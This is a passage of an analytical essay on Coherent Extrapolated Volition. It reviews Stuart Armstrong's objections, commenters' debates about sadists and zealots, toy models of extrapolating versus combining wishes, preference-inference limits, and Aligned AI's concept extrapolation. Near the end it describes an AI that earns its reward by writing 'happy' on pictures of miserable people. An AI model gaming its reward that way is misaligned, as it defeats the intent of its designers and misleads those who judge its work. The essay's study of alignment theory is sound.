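People can disagree about which future is best and still find each other's choices acceptable. Suppose one person scores future A at 10, future B at 8 and a lifeless universe at 0, while another scores A at 8 and B at 10. Each would gladly live with the other's choice. Armstrong says one ideologue's paradise would be hell for the others, which means they would score it at −10. Habryka thinks the milder disagreement is typical, even for Putin.

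Even if he is right, CEV might not benefit. The AI looks for strong agreement, and these two people don't agree on A or on B, though a coin toss would satisfy both. For CEV to benefit, either the AI would have to search for futures that people could accept, or the two people's extrapolated selves would have to agree on the coin toss.

Several commenters on Habryka's post rejected the milder picture. Thane Ruthenis argued that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and expected Putin with an all-powerful AI to be worse than extinction. He and Habryka also disagreed about religious zealots who want sinners in hell. Habryka doubted that more than a few people would keep such a belief after learning everything there is to know. Ruthenis answered that a zealot may have stopped wanting hell for God's sake and come to think that a just world has a hell in it, a wish that could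 survive the loss of his faith. This limits how much agreement "knew more" can produce, because new facts remove a wish only when it depends on a false belief.

Another commenter described a man who hates someone so much that he sees reflection as a risk, because it might lead him to forgive. He would therefore reflect in a way that locked in the hatred. Habryka thought few people would endorse such a compulsion, and put the chance that Putin actively values torture at about 3%. Zach Stein-Perlman was more worried that Putin wouldn't reflect well at all. That is a reason to fear real dictators, but under CEV the AI does the reflecting for people. The hateful man is a harder case, because the AI would first consult his wishes about how to extrapolate him.

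Commenters also disagreed about what counts as acceptable. One would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka assumed that some number of happy lives would outweigh that person's suffering.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply posted on 6 May 2026, argues that the result may depend on the order of the steps in extrapolation. If Hitler gained perfect knowledge first, he might realise that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes. If he gained control over his own mind first, he might fear that learning would change him, and so make his Nazi ideals permanent. Knowledge first sounds better, but a biased person would misread what he learned, and removing the bias is already a change to his mind. One commenter answered that CEV considers every order and treats the differences as spread, but this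 leaves open how to weigh the different versions of Hitler.

The May post estimates that between 5% and 50% of people would keep hurting others even if they felt perfectly secure. It also describes people who would ruin the future without being cruel, such as someone who makes everyone mortal because they think death gives life meaning. One commenter put the share of people with more sadism than empathy at about 1%. Another accepted that 5% might take revenge on particular enemies, but thought fewer would want suffering on a large scale. The dispute depends on these figures, all of which are guesses.

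According to the post, a group's CEV is still safer than an individual's. If a group contains some good people, they might choose well for everyone, and people who don't care would go along as long as nobody bothered them. That is plausible for the indifferent people, because they wouldn't oppose what the good people agreed on. But a zealot who still wanted sinners in hell after reflection would oppose any plan that left hell out.

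## Combining wishes before extrapolating them, and Armstrong's other criticisms

At the end of his 2014 post, Armstrong wrote that he was no fan of CEV, but that it would be much better to construct humanity's coherent volition first and only then extrapolate it. This reverses Yudkowsky's order so as to find agreement before people's ideals can divide them. Armstrong gives no procedure, so it isn't obvious that his order would change the result.

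### When the order matters

A toy calculation, which isn't Armstrong's, gives one case where the order of combining and extrapolating matters. Suppose two people care only about decency, faith and liberty, which a fundamentalist weights (3, 4, 0) and a libertarian weights (3, 0, 4). Extrapolating a person means keeping only their strongest value, as a purist might wish for himself, and combining people means adding up their weights.

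| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate, then combine | (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4) | (0, 4, 4), with nothing shared |
| Combine, then extrapolate | (6, 4, 4) | (6, 0, 0), decency alone |

Neither person cares most about decency, but it comes out on top when the AI combines them first, because both of them have it.

The result depends on how abrupt that kind of extrapolation is. Suppose extrapolation instead doubles everyone's weights on faith and liberty. Extrapolating first gives (3, 8, 0) and (3, 0, 8), which add up to (6, 8, 8). Combining first gives (6, 4, 4), which also becomes (6, 8, 8), so decency falls behind the ideologies in either order. The order never matters if combining is addition and extrapolation is the same linear change for everyone, where each new weight is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones.

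Addition is also a poor way to model coherence. With four such fundamentalists and one libertarian, the total is (15, 16, 4), and extrapolation leaves only faith, which the libertarian doesn't care about. An AI that kept only what everyone shares would start from (3, 0, 0), however many people were on each side. That is probably closer to what Armstrong meant, since he speaks of a coherent volition, not a total.

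The drawback of combining first is that people are still ignorant at that point. They may disagree only because they have guessed differently about a fact, such as which box holds the diamond. Shared mistakes are worse. Suppose the value that both people weight at 3 is glory in battle instead of decency, and each would drop it on learning what battles are like. Glory disappears if the AI extrapolates them first, with that knowledge, but if it combines them first, glory gets a weight of 6 and becomes the only value left. The AI could correct the mistake afterwards if it had kept the beliefs behind each wish, but a bare list of agreed wishes doesn't contain them.

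It is also unclear whose ideals a combined volition would have. A fundamentalist can wish his faith were purer, but humanity's combined volition isn't a person, so it has no character to improve. The AI could combine people's wishes about their own characters too. The fundamentalist's wish to be more obedient might then cancel the libertarian's wish to be less so, perhaps leaving a shared wish to be kinder. This would weaken the clause about ideal selves, but nobody's private ideals would count for much.

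### Seven steps from altruism to the end of life

Armstrong distrusted extrapolation even for a single person, where there is no disagreement between people to resolve. A year earlier, in *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), he had called extrapolation his main objection to CEV and imagined where his own volition might end up.

Armstrong 1, the present Armstrong, wants to be more altruistic and to value other humans more. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience is poorly defined and extends his altruism to all living things. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses make the boundary of life unclear too, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 thinks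 there may be beauty in anything and makes himself value everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen, not that it would. He gives the last version's values no credit for having grown out of his own, because torture could also make him accept any values. One reply is that he would choose to follow this path, but he answers that he must change it now that he knows where it leads. He wants his initial values to dominate whenever there is a large conflict.

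Yudkowsky replied with a short scene in which he shows the story to a young AI as an example of how CEV shouldn't work. The AI asks him to identify the "first forbidden transition" and state a general rule against it. A commenter called cousin_it continued the scene by asking the AI for a little more intelligence to help answer, and the AI then asks for a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe. Other commenters tried to find the bad step. One blamed the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values, and another blamed the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them.

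One objection to the story is that the successive Armstrongs become more altruistic without thinking any better, whereas CEV is meant to improve both. One commenter pointed out that valuing "all worthwhile things" is circular, and expected a more intelligent Armstrong 5 to notice. Armstrong answered a similar complaint by saying that readers should substitute a drift they found convincing. But the story is weaker if better thinking would stop most such drifts, and nobody in the thread could show whether it would.

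A simpler safeguard would let the present person veto any change that leads to a result they find objectionable. The commenter who considered this noted that a committed racist would then never stop being racist, and suggested limiting extrapolation to two or three steps. Lukas Gloor compared using the veto to an eighteenth-century white man refusing to give black people rights because women might be next. By 2019 Armstrong had also rejected an absolute veto. He told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that some preferences have to change because they depend on false beliefs, but that the result should stay as close to the starting person as possible. He suggested asking what he, his idealised self and that self's idealised self would all think good, instead of letting the last of them decide.

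### When everyone ends up in the same place

In the comments on his 2013 post, Armstrong proposed examining how many end points, or attractors, CEV has. He argued that if there are few, the outcome depends more on the process than on people's starting values. When cousin_it suggested that this might instead mean morality is objective, Armstrong imagined ten trillion moral starting points leading to a thousand end points. He said that moral realism would then be wrong and the process would be "clearly flawed".

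Those figures put ten billion starting points behind the average end point, so most of what distinguished people at the beginning would be gone. Another commenter, gjm, saw no reason to call this a flaw, because there might be far fewer satisfactory end points than starting points. Students can make a hundred different errors in a sum and all reach the same answer once they correct them. Counting end points doesn't show whether a process corrects mistakes or erases values, so someone would have to look at what people lost on the way.

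In the 2019 interview, Armstrong used the same argument against reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising their preferences until they fit together and the person approves of them. He noted that having no preferences at all is a very stable equilibrium. He also said that if many different minds reach similar results, the process is "throwing away a lot of the details of your input data".

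Armstrong doesn't connect this with his 2014 argument, but together they would give CEV a problem either way. If extrapolation makes people's wishes diverge, the AI has too little agreement to act on, and if it makes them converge, the agreement may come from the procedure. Coherence wouldn't prevent the outcome in the story of the seven Armstrongs, since everyone might drift to the same values and unanimously wish for a lifeless world. On this reading, combining present wishes first is attractive both because those wishes agree more and because it ties the result to people as they are.

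In a later comment, under his post *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022), Armstrong wrote that idealising a person seems vulnerable to "negative attractors", but that Yudkowsky's latest version of CEV has less of this problem. He didn't say why. One possible reason is that Arbital's summary leaves out the phrase about being more the people we wished we were. It instead describes people who know what the AI knows, think as fast as it does, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or more ability to change themselves. That wording would also weaken the 2014 argument, though people who can change themselves could still do so in pursuit of their ideals.

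### Finding out what people want now

Whether the AI combines wishes or extrapolates them first, it must start with some account of what each person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot infer this account from behaviour alone.

They describe everything a person does as a policy, π, which assigns an action to every situation. A reward function, R, assigns a value to each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The AI is given the complete policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

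Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. More observation can't help, because the AI can already predict everything the person will do. The AI has no safe policy to follow either, since for any policy there is a reward function by which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest possible regret.

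The usual solution to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. Some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as a person who wants nothing and acts as they do regardless, or one who is rewarded for whatever they do. A sensible account of human biases and wishes is likely to be more complicated than these, and there is also an account with the opposite reward function that is about as complex. For example, someone who wants to be kind and usually manages it is hardly simpler to describe than someone who wants to be cruel and almost always fails.

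This part of the result is less formal than the first theorem. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could make the right answer the shortest. The conclusion is that the AI needs normative assumptions, which concern what people value or how they plan and can't be learned from any observation.

The result doesn't rule out CEV, because Yudkowsky's AI would examine Fred's mind as well as his behaviour. But it would still need a rule for which parts of his mind count as wishes. Fred's hatred of Steve could be something he values or a fault that keeps him from what he values, and how the AI classifies it largely determines how it extrapolates his wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of the necessary assumptions. The fundamentalist and the libertarian could probably agree that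 a drunk man isn't acting on his real wishes, but they might not agree about an atheist or a monk.

### Adding up utilities

Armstrong had already sketched a way to combine people's wishes in *CEV-inspired models* (2011). He complained there that nobody could say what CEV would do because nobody had an explicit model of it, and argued that even a bad model would be an improvement. In his model, the AI works out what each person would choose in a wide range of hypothetical situations. Where the choices are inconsistent, it repairs them using the person's stated preferences about their preferences. It then rescales each person's utility so that 1 is the best the AI could do for them and 0 is the worst, and adds the results together.

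This is Yudkowsky's order, with extrapolation first, although the extrapolation only makes people consistent. Nobody learns anything or grows up.

A commenter objected that if Alice and Bob both like cookies but Bob also hates whippings, Alice will get more cookies. For example, suppose a cookie is worth 1 to each of them and a whipping is worth −9 to Bob. Alice's utilities run from 0 to 1 and Bob's from −9 to 1. After rescaling, a cookie adds 1 to Alice's score but only 0.1 to Bob's, even if nobody ever whips anyone. Armstrong replied that the AI could first discard every outcome that it could improve for one person without making it worse for another. That removes the outcomes with whippings, so a cookie adds the same amount to each person's score.

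His fix works only while nobody wants Bob whipped. If there is also a sadist who cares about nothing else, the AI whips Bob again, because doing so adds 1 to the sadist's score and takes only 0.9 from Bob's. By 2019 Armstrong favoured removing "anti-altruistic" preferences before combining different people's preferences, but he was unsure where to draw the line. He would let a chess player enjoy an opponent's defeat, but would not let anyone have a person lowered into boiling acid. A related post, *Combining individual preference utility functions*, adds that many people's preferences concern how other people behave, including which religious or cultural beliefs they hold. The fundamentalist's wishes for his neighbours fall somewhere between the chess player's and the sadist's.

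Another commenter on the 2011 model pointed out that people who expected the AI to measure them this way would have reason to change their preferences to gain more influence. Armstrong agreed that a method can't always give people no reason to lie and also find Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

He was still not very worried about aggregation. When a commenter on the 2022 post called coherence the tricky part of CEV and cited impossibility results about combining preferences, Armstrong replied that it was "much more feasible" in practice. The AI could put everyone's utilities on some scale that was not too unreasonable, add them and maximise the sum.

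That is consistent with his claim that coherence becomes harder the more the AI extrapolates, because adding people's weights doesn't require coherence. The weights have a total even when people want opposite things. Adding them instead of requiring agreement would therefore remove the difficulty he raised in 2014, but it would also remove people's power to block what they strongly oppose, as happens to Bob.

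### Armstrong's own alternatives

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function. He contrasts the result with reflective equilibrium and other philosophical ideals, but doesn't compare his method directly with CEV. He does borrow Yudkowsky's idea of a Last Judge as a precaution.

Armstrong starts with partial preferences, the comparisons people make within their own mental models, such as wishing they were rich rather than poor. Defining preferences this way is one of the normative assumptions that the 2017 result requires. The AI fills gaps with short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, and adds them up, weighting each by how strongly the person feels about it. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous,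 raise or lower the weights of the others. The AI also corrects for false beliefs, but it doesn't improve the person's character beyond what they already want, so a bigot would get a bigoted utility function.

The AI combines each person's many present wishes without first imagining a wiser version of that person. It finishes each person's utility function before combining these functions across people, so Armstrong didn't adopt the order he had suggested in 2014. The AI doesn't carry out the long idealisation that worried him.

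Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, even when the person feels certain, because familiar concepts may break down there. He doesn't mention the four ideologues, but this bears closely on them. A fundamentalist's plan for the universe would count for less than his views on how to treat a neighbour. This would make people's utility functions more alike, but only because the designers had decided in advance that distant ideals were less trustworthy.

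Armstrong gave the agenda a 10% chance of working as a route to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful elsewhere. In the 2019 interview, he admitted that the agenda had two large gaps. People would probably reject any account of their values that a machine gave them, and he couldn't define continued moral improvement in a way that clearly differed from random drift. A commenter on the agenda doubted that standard machine learning could extend a preference for happy experiences to every possible physical system, since that requires knowing which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet do this.

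In 2022 Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, a company working on what they called value extrapolation. In a comment on the post announcing the company, he explained that CEV extrapolates the person, whereas value extrapolation extends the concepts in which people express their values to new circumstances. As of mid-2026, his most recent post listed on LessWrong's CEV page was an April 2022 index of his posts on this work.

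In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with the word written on each picture. As long as the faces and words match, the AI has no need to distinguish them. If it learns to change the words, it could earn its reward by writing "happy" on pictures of miserable people. Armstrong wants the AI to detect that the two features no longer match and produce several possible interpretations of the reward.

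He also gave a moral example, in which the declaration that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women. He regards this as a successful extension of a value, even though it went beyond what the declaration's writers intended. But some old concepts have several plausible successors, and people may disagree about which to choose, so the problem of coherence can recur for individual concepts. When a commenter on the founding post asked whose way of extrapolating values the company would use, the reply was that it aimed to satisfy one given human first and generalise from there.

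Armstrong told the podcast's host that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to find. Even for a single person, the AI could either extend the person's everyday values first and then fit them to their ideals, or extend the ideals first and then adjust the everyday values to match. Armstrong didn't know which order would work better, and believed that experiments with real systems would help more than theory in finding out.
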